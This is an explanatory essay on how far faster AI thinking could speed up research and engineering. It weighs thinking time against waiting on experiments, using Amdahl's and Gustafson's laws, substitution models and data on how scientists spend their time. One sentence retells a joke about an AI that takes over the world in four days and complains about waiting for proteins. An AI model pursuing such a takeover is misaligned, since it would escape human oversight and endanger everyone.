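# How much faster thinking speeds up real work: thought-bound and world-bound tasks

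## What does it mean for work to be limited by thinking or by the world?

How long a task takes depends only partly on how fast the worker thinks. Suppose a biologist spends two days designing an experiment on cultured cells, leaves the cells to grow for seven days, and then spends a day analyzing the results. An AI that reasons exactly as well as the biologist but a hundred times faster would finish the three days of thinking in about 43 minutes, but the cells would still take seven days to grow. During that week, the AI could do as much thinking as the biologist would in 700 round-the-clock days, which is 16,800 hours, or about eight years of forty-hour weeks. Yet the whole experiment would only shrink from ten days to a little over seven. How much such an AI could speed up research, engineering or strategy depends on how much of the time in each goes to thinking and how much goes to processes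 like cell growth, which faster thinking doesn't shorten.

Thought-bound work finishes sooner when the people or AIs doing it think faster. The duration of world-bound work depends instead on experiments, production, computing runs, data collection or other people's responses. Few projects are entirely one or the other, and they become more world-bound as thinking speeds up. In the cell experiment, thinking takes 30 percent of the total time at human speed but less than half a percent at a hundred times human speed, so thinking even faster would barely shorten the experiment. Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes this limit.

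Subjective time is how much thinking time a fast mind has in a given period of calendar time. It equals the calendar time multiplied by the mind's speed relative to a person's.

| Calendar wait | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times | At 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory closed for 8 hours overnight | 3.3 days | 33 days | 9 years |
| A 72-hour order for custom peptides (short protein chains) | 30 days | 10 months | 82 years |
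| A one-week cell culture | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 190 years |
| One year of drug testing | 10 years | 100 years | 10,000 years |

### Speed, number and quality

Serial speed, meaning how fast one mind thinks, is easy to confuse with two other advantages an AI might have, which are running many copies at once and thinking better thoughts. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, compares the three to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. In another example from the notes, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

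Adding copies helps less than adding speed when one step has to wait for the result of another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this property of time "serial causal depth" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. Yudkowsky also points out that the chipmaker Intel has not doubled its research staff to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast. He also cites the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a "World Team" over the internet. About five thousand people voted on a typical move, and Kasparov won in 62 moves. The game is weaker evidence than it looks, as Yudkowsky concedes in a later note, because Kasparov was apparently reading the team's discussion forum as he played.

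In the cell laboratory, the three advantages help in different ways. A hundred copies of the AI can run a hundred cultures at once if somebody supplies the incubators, but each culture still takes a week. Better thinking may identify the one culture worth running. Serial speed shortens the design and analysis.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does whatever a human intellect does, only faster by several factors of ten. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's passage about an emulation at ten thousand times human speed, which reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, while a friend's dropped teacup seems to take several hours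 to reach the carpet. (A fall from table height lasts about 0.4 seconds, so about an hour would be more accurate.) The thesis would have to be in a field like philosophy or mathematics, because a doctorate that relies on twenty successive week-long laboratory cultures would still take twenty weeks.

Speed superintelligence is the natural case to study for AI that stays at human level in quality, because developers can increase speed and run more copies through hardware and engineering, without discovering how to make the thinking better. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, assumed a speed of 10 to 100 times the human rate. He based the figure on the systems of the day, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to run slower and newer chips faster, and until then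 the two effects had roughly canceled out.

Pages per minute are an imperfect measure of thinking speed, though. If a model needs ten pages of working to settle what a person settles in one, its speed advantage is a tenth of what its page rate implies. Yudkowsky expected a similar inefficiency in the first human-designed AIs, which would probably take far more successive steps per thought than necessary. He also doubted that faster hardware would matter much in the long run, because the serial speed of processors had barely risen between 2004 and 2013. He expected the gains to come from better algorithms.

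### The dispute over "thinkism"

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *Thinkism* on the blog The Technium. Kelly criticized a scenario circulating at the time, in which a smarter-than-human AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to peptide laboratories and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building more advanced machines. Kelly argues that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared, and that people who expect otherwise confuse intelligence with work.

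Kelly gives two reasons but does not fully separate them. One is that many of the needed data do not exist yet. An AI could read the whole scientific literature and still not know how a cell ages, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The other is that experiments on living things take years, months or at best days. Simulation does not remove this delay, because someone still has to check the simulated cell against a real one, at the real cell's pace. The distinction matters because new equipment can supply missing data, as a collider does, but an extra incubator does not make a cell divide sooner.

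*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, starts from the opposite premise, that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilization develops. If that is right, most delays that seem to come from the world happen because no one has had the necessary idea yet.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, considers whether experiments have to keep to human calendar time. It lists four ways to speed them up: running each one faster, getting more out of each, running many at once, and choosing the most useful ones first. Its example of running many at once is a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds in one cycle. To run each experiment faster, it proposes artificial chemical networks that would imitate a cell's processes at higher speed, and very small physical experiments, such as dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond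 in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of a weight from a tower.

Only the first of these remedies shortens the week that a culture takes, and for cells the reply contains only a conjecture, with no working example. The rest reduce the number of weeks, which could still save a great deal of time. According to the reply, a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. If the thousand had to run one after another, a week each, nineteen years of work would become ten weeks. But this is a supposition about the quality of thought. A mind that is only faster has more time to plan each experiment, and it would take a further argument to show that more planning time could reduce the number of experiments a hundredfold.

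*Think Twice* also makes Kelly's position more extreme than it was. It treats as absurd the idea that thinking ten million times faster would have a negligible effect on science, but Kelly had written that discovery would "hopefully be significantly accelerated." The disagreement is over how much it would accelerate. The paper's description of such a mind supports Kelly's case as much as its own. In one week, the mind would experience as much time as has passed since *Homo sapiens* emerged, but a cell culture that takes a week to grow would keep it waiting for all of that time.

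Yudkowsky's treatment of the same question is more useful because it goes field by field. High-energy physics waits for accelerators, and much of astronomy waits for expensive space telescopes. If astronomers thought twice as fast and nothing else changed, they would still have to wait for telescope time. Theoretical mathematics, by contrast, was limited in 2013 almost entirely by how fast mathematicians could think. For fields in between, Yudkowsky suggests looking at whether the equipment sits idle. Observatories and accelerators schedule every minute of their apparatus, but most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which implies that the researchers' brains limit the work more than the instruments do.

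The test is clever, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky draws. Cells keep growing after the lights go out, so experiments may still be running in a dark laboratory. An idle instrument shows only that researchers working at today's speed don't use it all the time. A machine used eight hours a day can handle at most three times its current load, so researchers working a hundred times faster would reach its limit almost at once.

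Yudkowsky acknowledges this difficulty but argues that once thought is abundant and instruments are scarce, a sensible agent would put its resources into better instruments, which people had little reason to do while their own slow thinking was the limit. He grants that building instruments takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm, so physical equipment could hold an AI back for a time. But he suggests picturing an entire high-speed civilization in a box with a slow internet connection, drawing every inference it can from its data and looking for the quickest route to faster tools. He thought that if an AI could predict protein structure by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology was liable to follow "very soon thereafter." AlphaFold, a protein-structure program, has since gone a long way toward solving the prediction problem, and nanotechnology of that kind has not followed. This counts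 against the "very soon," though not decisively, since AlphaFold is a narrow program and no fast general mind has worked on the remaining steps.

The same discussion includes a joke about an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins to arrive. Such an AI would think nearly two million times faster than a person, so a wait that seems very long to it could be short in calendar time. Calendar time is what matters to anyone who wants to know when a drug or a machine will be ready, and Yudkowsky concludes that the total time spent waiting may not look very long from outside.

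### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

Amodei's essay frames this in economic terms. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots helps little once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes asking in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence," meaning how much a little more intelligence helps with a given task, and over what period, when everything else the task needs stays the same. For an AI that thinks as well as a human, the question becomes how much a little more speed helps.

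Amodei guesses that five things limit very capable AI: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. He calls only the physical laws absolute. For example, nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Intrinsic complexity is also a nearly absolute limit, at least for chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error *e* grows as *e* × exp(*kt*), a forecast stays within a tolerance *E* until the time *t* = ln(*E*/*e*)/*k*. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only about 6.9/*k* to that time, no matter how far ahead the forecast already reached. Extra thinking without better measurements adds even less.

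The other limits weaken over time, to different degrees. Particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories, and an AI could help build the larger accelerator needed to collect it. Legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits hold back some technologies that work, but an AI might help improve the trial system, or improve the science until trials can be smaller. Even the speed of the outside world is only partly fixed, since a new method might let researchers learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals.

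Amodei thinks some minimum time remains that no amount of intelligence can remove. Experiments and hardware have a certain delay, and researchers need a certain number of rounds to learn what they cannot deduce. If a project needs *n* rounds in sequence and each takes time *L*, it cannot finish sooner than *n* × *L*. Running many projects in parallel does not change that minimum. Better ideas can lower *n*, and better methods can lower *L*. Faster thinking lowers neither by itself, though it may produce those ideas and methods sooner.

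Amodei expects AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, though he calls this a guess. He is assuming millions of copies of a system that is both smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times faster, so his figure can't be used to estimate the effect of speed alone.

Physics leaves much more room to speed up computation than communication. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), finds that computer components switch about five orders of magnitude more slowly than the hard limits for ordinary matter allow. But signals in optical fiber already travel at about 70 percent of the speed of light, so a round trip to the far side of the Earth takes at least 0.19 seconds. A mind running at a hundred times human speed would experience that delay as 19 seconds, and one at ten thousand times would experience it as about half an hour.

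Sensing gets harder as well. A sensor that takes *f* readings a second from a source of intensity *I* collects only *I*/*f* units of energy per reading. When light arrives as randomly timed photons, taking readings a hundred times as often gives each one a hundredth of the photons and ten times the relative noise. Acting also involves delays. A signal traveling at speed *v* takes 2*L*/*v* to cross a device of length *L* and return, during which a processor running at frequency *f* goes through 2*Lf*/*v* cycles. (Sandberg's paper prints *f* in the denominator, which must be a slip, because a faster processor gets through more cycles in the same time.) The response time of many mechanical parts is also proportional to their size, so small devices suit fast controllers better. Cells are already small, however, and putting them in a smaller dish does not make them divide sooner.

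## How do you calculate the limit on the speed-up?

Two numbers are enough for a first estimate of how much faster thinking shortens a task. One is the thought-bound share, *p*, and the other is the speed of thought relative to a person's, *s*. Suppose the task takes one unit of time at human speed. Thinking fills *p* of that time and waiting fills the remaining 1 − *p*. A mind *s* times as fast gets through the thinking in *p*/*s*, but the waiting takes as long as before, so the whole task now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Amdahl's law is the old time divided by the new:

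speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Faster thinking doesn't shorten the waiting, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), the Amdahl limit, where *p* is the share of the original time spent thinking. In the ten-day cell experiment, *p* is 0.3, so the limit is 1.43. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a human already reaches 1.42.

| Thought-bound share | Speed-up at 10 times human speed | At 100 times | At 10,000 times | Amdahl limit |
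|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

A task reaches half its maximum speed-up when the remaining thinking takes as long as the waiting, which happens at *s* = *p*/(1 − *p*). That means thinking at nine times human speed for a task that is 90 percent thinking, and 99 times for one that is 99 percent thinking. Further increases in thinking speed add less and less to the speed-up.

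Small errors in *p* matter most when *p* is close to one. At a hundred times human speed, raising *p* from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the speed-up from 34 to 50, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 changes almost nothing. Anyone who predicts a fiftyfold speed-up therefore has to know the waiting share to within a fraction of a percentage point.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although his short paper contains no equations. Amdahl (1967) argued against computers built from many processors working side by side. About 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary production runs went to data housekeeping, which apparently had to be done in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Extra processors could then make the work at most five to seven times as fast.

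### When waits overlap

Amdahl added that the limit would hold even if a separate processor did the housekeeping while the rest of the program ran. If housekeeping makes up a fifth of the work, the program still can't finish in less than a fifth of the original time. Running the two parts at the same time only lets the program reach that limit sooner, once the rest runs four times as fast, and speeding up the rest any further doesn't save time.

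The same thing happens in projects where people think while they wait. Suppose an engineering team orders a custom part that takes eight weeks to arrive. The team spends six of those weeks writing control software, and after the delivery it needs two more weeks to work out how to fit the part and the software together. Only the last two weeks of thinking lie on the critical path, because finishing the software early doesn't make the part arrive any sooner. The project takes ten weeks, so the thought-bound share is 0.2 and the limit is 1.25. Counting all eight weeks of thinking would wrongly give a share of 0.8 and a limit of 5.

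The critical path can also change as thinking speeds up. Suppose the software takes nine weeks instead of six, so that the project takes eleven weeks and its critical path consists entirely of thinking. The speed-up is still limited to 11/8, or about 1.4, because the delivery takes eight weeks however fast the team thinks. Applying Amdahl's law to the original critical path would give no limit, but the delivery moves onto the critical path once the team can write the software in under eight weeks.

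A safer calculation covers every chain of steps in the project. If chain *i* has total waiting time *w*ᵢ and total thinking time *t*ᵢ, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the project takes as long as the largest value of *w*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ/*s*. The limit on the speed-up is the original duration divided by the largest *w*ᵢ.

### The same calendar time, a larger problem

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up for a task of fixed size. John Gustafson, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, objected that people rarely use faster computers just to finish the same task sooner. His paper *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported speed-ups between 1,016 and 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for simulations of beam stress, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. The sequential share in these programs was 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200.

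Gustafson argued that users with a more powerful machine choose a finer grid or more time steps, and let the program run for about as long as before. The sequential parts, such as loading the program, don't grow with the problem, so nearly all the added work can be divided among processors running in parallel.

To apply this to thinking, fix the calendar time at one unit and let *q* be the share of it that the fast mind spends thinking. Waiting takes up the other 1 − *q*. A person doing the same work would need the same waits but *s* times as long for the thinking:

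scaled speed-up = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *s*

If a mind at a hundred times human speed spends half of a one-year project thinking, a person would need 50 years for the same thinking and half a year for the same waiting, so the speed-up is 50.5. Gustafson's law gets this figure from the share of the accelerated run spent thinking, which is one half. Amdahl's law gets it from the share at human speed, which is 50 of 50.5 years, so *p* is about 0.99. The speed-up of about 2 that Amdahl's law gives for a half-thinking task applies when thinking takes half the time at human speed.

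In general, *p* = *qs* / ((1 − *q*) + *qs*). *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) concluded that the two laws are mathematically identical and that the long argument between their supporters came from misunderstanding them. For example, putting the cell experiment's 30 percent thinking share, measured at human speed, into Gustafson's formula gives a speed-up of 30.7 instead of 1.42.

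The extra thinking is useful only if it solves a larger problem that somebody wants solved, without adding more waiting. A team with a week to prepare for a negotiation might use a fast AI to work through almost two years of scenarios, which helps if one of them changes the team's plan. If the only question is whether a compound kills a culture of cells, and the test takes a week, two years of thinking during that week won't produce the answer sooner. And if each new idea needs its own experiment, more thinking means more waiting unless the experiments can run in parallel.

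*Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report, also points out that in scientific computing the work often grows much faster than the size of the problem. In a three-dimensional simulation, for example, halving the grid spacing may also require halving the time step, which multiplies the work by sixteen. The 50.5-fold gain above would then allow a grid only about 2.7 times as fine.

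### Allowing for substitution

Neither law lets extra thinking stand in for an experiment. Economists allow for this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let *x* be the amount of thinking and *y* the amount of experimenting, both equal to 1 at the start, and let *p* now be the weight on thinking:

output = (*p* × *x*^θ + (1 − *p*) × *y*^θ)^(1/θ)

The formula is an average of *x* and *y*, and the number θ determines which kind. At θ = 1, it is the arithmetic average, and either input can fully replace the other. As θ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric average. At θ = −1, it is the harmonic average, and as θ falls toward minus infinity, output comes to depend only on the scarcer input. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 gives an elasticity of one half.

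With equal weights and a hundred times as much thinking, the arithmetic average gives 50.5 times the output, the geometric average 10 times and the harmonic average 1.98 times. If only the scarcer input counts, output doesn't rise at all. The harmonic average gives the same result as Amdahl's law, which is the formula with *x* = *s*, *y* = 1 and θ = −1.

In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones uses an exam and a rocket to explain the difference between arithmetic and harmonic averages. An exam grade is an arithmetic average, so 98 percent is a fine result, but a rocket with 2 percent of its systems failing may not fly. Jones says "Bottlenecks kill infinities" because the harmonic average of one and infinity is only two.

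### Benjamin Jones's model of research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses this kind of average to model a laboratory with a fixed budget. Research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. Machines here include AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. The laboratory divides its budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible, and it gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would.

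The effect of better AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks (θ). Jones's results are for progress per dollar and use shares of spending, where Amdahl's law uses shares of time.

For the main examples, Jones takes θ = −1 and assumes that machines account for a third of research spending. US and OECD statistics put labor's share at about two-thirds. A 1 percent improvement in the machines then speeds up progress by a third of a percent, and each further improvement adds less. If the machines became infinitely productive at what they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. A hundredfold improvement would speed it up by a factor of 2.04.

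Amdahl's limit for speeding up a third of the work is 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. Jones's figure is higher because the laboratory can move its money. When machines become infinitely productive, their tasks stop holding back the rest, which alone raises output by a factor of 1.5. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that it spent on those tasks to the human tasks, which previously got two-thirds, so it does 1.5 times as much of each. The two gains multiply to 2.25, the square of the Amdahl limit.

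The gain from moving the money is 1.5 whatever the value of θ, but the other gain depends heavily on it:

| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Gain if no money moves | Gain if the freed money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| −1/2 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| −1/3 | 0.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

If the slow part is a wait that money can't shorten, like the week of cell growth, 2.25 overestimates the speed-up in calendar time.

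Jones also considers it unrealistic for AI to improve everything in the machine budget, which includes buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinitely capable AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44.

The gains are much larger when AI takes over work that people do now. If infinitely capable AI takes over all the machine tasks and a quarter of the human tasks, the limit is a 4-fold speed-up. At half of the human tasks the limit is 9-fold, and at 90 percent it is 225-fold. Jones concludes that for tenfold acceleration, the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Amodei's imagined data center full of geniuses would fall short of tenfold if more than half of human research tasks had to happen outside a computer.

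The figure of 225 is very sensitive to its assumptions. If machines start out doing half of all tasks, as in Jones's example, and are a hundred times more productive instead of infinitely productive, taking over 90 percent of the human tasks speeds up progress by a factor of about 59. If half of the present machine spending goes on apparatus that AI doesn't improve, even infinitely capable AI gives a factor of only about 18. All these figures describe the initial jump in progress, and the longer-run gain in a field's growth rate will be smaller if discoveries get harder to make as the field advances.

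### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones bases the choice of θ = −1 mainly on Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), which estimated how team members' individual citation records combine to predict the impact of their joint papers and patents. The less-cited members influenced a team's impact more than the more-cited ones, and that impact was typically close to the harmonic average of the members' records. Across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, the estimates of θ were always negative, with a median of about −1.

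The study varied the people on a team, not the machines, as Jones acknowledges in a footnote. Jones argues that the same analytic principles apply to machines, but that is a large inference. A weak coauthor may lower a paper's quality through poor judgment that affects every part of it. That effect is little evidence of what happens when one step, such as data analysis, becomes a thousand times faster. Citations also measure the impact of finished work, not how long it took. Varying the machines would give better evidence, and research on whether computing power can replace AI researchers is an attempt to do this.

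Jones's other evidence comes from the history of research tools. A computer takes a minute to do the matrix calculation for a large regression, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. Jones admitted in the San Francisco Fed talk that it is hard to say how to measure such progress. Jones also pointed out that over five decades, calculations per dollar have grown by a factor of about 10^17, while the economy's average productivity has roughly tripled.

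The computing example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a modest overall gain might reflect either a strong bottleneck or a small weight on computing. If that weight were only 3 percent, even a geometric average, which has no upper limit, would turn a 10^17-fold increase in computing into an overall gain of about threefold. The evidence as a whole makes a negative θ plausible, but it doesn't distinguish well between −1/2 and −3. The table shows how much that difference matters.

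### Weak links in the whole economy

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to economic growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), where they call the tasks that remain slow "weak links." They calculate how much total output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and no resources moved to the others. Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, and making it infinitely productive would raise total output by only about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Doing the same for all cognitive labor that could be done remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of output, would raise the total by 50 percent, or by 18 percent with their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

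Computers' share of income is better evidence than the growth in calculations per dollar. In the US private business sector, that share fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent in recent years, even as computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one would have this effect, because the price of computing would fall faster than its quantity grew. Studies of how easily capital replaces labor mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, which in the paper's model are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks.

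They attribute most past growth to using machines for more tasks. They estimate that at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. This estimate relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge when each task was automated, a method they call "heroic." Halving the measured rate of automation almost eliminates the growth advantage they find for machines over people.

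Their forecasts vary widely depending on how quickly machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector, incomes in 2060 will be only 13 percent above their previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Charles Jones similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth has to wait until the vast majority of weak links have been automated. For example, people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion very quickly.

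### Reorganizing the work

All these calculations are based on how people divide up work today, when thinking is slow and expensive. If thinking became fast and cheap, people would reorganize the work to use more of it.

The Amdahl limit holds only for a given method, and a faster thinker may do better with a different one. Suppose the biologist in the cell experiment could replace the seven-day culture with a two-day test whose noisy results take ten days to analyze. With two days of design, the test would take a person fourteen days in total, so the biologist chooses the culture, which takes ten. An AI thinking a hundred times faster would need just over two days with the test and just over seven with the culture. By switching to the test, it would finish 4.7 times faster than the biologist, more than three times the Amdahl limit of 1.43. Whether such alternatives exist has to be checked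 separately for each field.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related objection to the weak-links model. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice there would be intense economic pressure to work on the bottlenecks. Coey adds that AI may change some of the numbers the model holds constant, such as how readily scientists build on earlier work. Better machines may also help people do the slow tasks, whereas in the model each task is done by either people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

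Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the pace of automation in the forecasts, not the structure of the model. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers by around the end of the decade. Weak links would remain, but they would mostly be things like energy rather than human labor. Robots would only partly help someone waiting on an experiment, since they can take over a technician's work but can't shorten the wait itself.

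Charles Jones and Tonetti allow for some reorganization. They treat a task as something lasting, like tilling soil, which farmers have done by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. A better method counts as higher productivity at the same task. But they leave out the possibility of dropping a task altogether, as the biologist drops the week-long culture.

Amdahl conceded that engineers had always overcome the bottlenecks of earlier computers, but he noted that "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." Faster thinking can also create new slow tasks. In particle physics, computers transformed data analysis, yet people still do a large share of the important research tasks. Benjamin Jones suggests this may be partly because new tools give people new things to do.

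## How much of research and engineering is thinking?

All these formulas need the thought-bound share, and hardly anyone has measured it. To measure it, an observer would have to follow a project from start to finish and record when each step began and ended, which earlier steps it had to wait for, and whether people were thinking, working with their hands or waiting. The observer could then calculate when the project would have finished if the thinking had taken no time, which gives the limit on the speed-up.

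Nights and weekends count as thinking time if work stopped only because the thinker was resting. Designing a part over five consecutive working days also takes up the four nights in between, and a mind that finishes the design in minutes saves those nights too. If a test keeps running overnight, that night counts as waiting time.

Most available data measure things such as working hours, spending on staff or how people divide their week. These are easier to measure than the thought-bound share, but can differ greatly from it.

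### Hours and days in one project

Suppose an engineer designs and tests a new seal for a pump, and for simplicity every day is a working day. The log might look like this:

| Step | Days | Hours of thinking | Hours of hands-on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the seal | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Wait for a supplier to machine it | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit it to a test pump | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Run the pump, with a short daily check | 16 | 0 | 8 |
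| Take the pump apart and measure the wear | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Analyze the results and write the report | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 80 | 20 |

Thinking makes up 80 percent of the project's labor but 20 percent of its calendar time. Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to 5 times if thinking's share is measured in labor hours, and to 1.25 times if it is measured in calendar days. With an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as the engineer, the project would take 40.1 days instead of 50, so calendar days are the right measure. Using labor hours overstates the speedup because the machining and the test run take 37 days but only eight hours of the engineer's labor.

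Hours of work do determine how many projects one person can handle. The engineer works 400 hours in 50 days, enough for four such projects at once. If an AI did all the thinking, each project would need only 20 hours of the engineer's time, and the engineer could handle twenty in the same 400 hours, given enough suppliers and test pumps. The firm would finish five times as many seals a year, but each customer would still wait 40 days.

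Staff costs are a similarly flawed measure of how much of research is thinking. In US and OECD statistics, two-thirds of research spending goes to labor, but that includes the pay of technicians who do hands-on work. The figure also understates waiting, which often adds little to spending. A week in an incubator costs much less than a week of a biologist's salary. Expensive equipment can distort the figure in the other direction, because a costly microscope adds a lot to spending even if the work on it takes only an hour.

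A time diary doesn't show waiting, because people do other work while they wait. During the 16-day test, the engineer's diary would show full days of thinking about other pumps.

### What scientists do with their time

*A Week in a Scientist's Life* (Grimwade) reports a survey of 347 readers of the magazine *The Scientist*. They worked an average of 52 hours a week, ranging from 30 to 95, and spent more than half of that time on experiments, writing and reading. That total combines hands-on work with thinking, so we can infer little from it about the time spent on either.

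*How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's report on 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models, gives more detailed estimates. Benjamin Jones, whose laboratory budget model appeared in the previous section, is one of its lead authors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists the estimated shares of research time as 28.6 percent for gathering data, 27.6 percent for analyzing it and 7.1 percent for generating ideas and hypotheses. Writing and communication take another 16 percent.

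These shares exclude the 63.4 percent of researchers' time that goes to other work, such as teaching and reviewing, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. Gathering data therefore takes only about a tenth of the whole working week, and generating ideas less than 3 percent.

Time spent on other work affects the thought-bound share. A scientist who can spend only 36.6 percent of the week on research takes 2.7 times as long to do a project's thinking as one who does research full time. That delay looks like waiting in the project's calendar, but it would disappear if an AI did the thinking, even at human speed.

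These figures come from a dataset of 7,262 research tasks published in *SciNet* (Althoff 2026), not from time diaries or direct timing. Althoff, another of the report's lead authors, built the dataset with Cristian Alamos. They used a language model to describe the tasks and their features, including how many hours a year a researcher spends on each. They checked the dataset against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols, which are better evidence of which tasks researchers do than of how many hours a year the tasks take.

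In the same dataset, hands-on tasks take 38 to 41 percent of research hours in agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, and about 4 percent in most other fields, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026). The Anthropic team used these shares to model how much research output would rise if AI did all the other work. Output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as statistics, economics and mathematics, but only three- or fourfold in the laboratory sciences.

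These figures measure output, such as the number of seals per year, not how soon a given project finishes. The ceiling of about 16 is a ratio of prices, because the team assumed that $6 of AI time replaces an hour of a researcher's time, which costs $95. Halving the price of AI would double the ceiling, but a faster AI at the same price per task would leave it unchanged.

The gain for laboratory sciences also depends on moving money to hands-on work. If 40 percent of the work stays hands-on and the rest becomes 16 times cheaper, Jones's laboratory model with θ = −1 gives a gain of 3.3 when the laboratory spends its savings on more hands-on work, and 2.3 when it doesn't. Waiting for cells to grow or animals to breed isn't labor, so the gain for a single project in these fields is probably lower still.

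Records of AI use can't replace time-use data either. In a sample of 1,819 academics, reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026, *Science at the Frontier*). But people use a chatbot where it helps, which may have little to do with which parts of a project take the most time.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a ten-day project in which AI agents wrote and evaluated multiple-choice questions. The project took about 80 hours of a researcher's time. Building and running the software pipeline took 52.5 percent of those hours, collecting and formatting data took 12.5 percent, and framing the problem, designing the evaluation and interpreting the results took 35 percent. Nearly all of this is work at a computer, so a fast AI might have finished in much less than ten days.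 We can't say how much less without knowing how long the agents' runs took and which ones the researcher had to wait for.

Minnesota NLP, a research group at the University of Minnesota, is recruiting laboratories to measure this more closely. Its ResearchWorkflow project is meant to record whole research projects lasting 6 to 12 months, in departments from chemistry to civil engineering. The recordings could supply the missing figures if they include start and finish dates and the reason for each delay.

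### Engineering

Manufacturers and product developers often compare the time someone spends actively working on an item with the total time from order to delivery. This is closer to the right measurement because it counts days when nobody works on the item. But active time includes assembly and machining as well as thinking, and some of the idle time is thought-bound. A drawing that sits for two weeks on a busy engineer's desk would move on the same day if the engineer could work through the backlog in an afternoon.

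Engineering schedules have the right structure, since they list tasks, durations and dependencies, but a single task can mix work and waiting. A line reading "detailed design, twelve weeks" may include four weeks of waiting for a supplier's dimensions or a customer's approval. Schedules also record what planners expected, which often differs from what happened.

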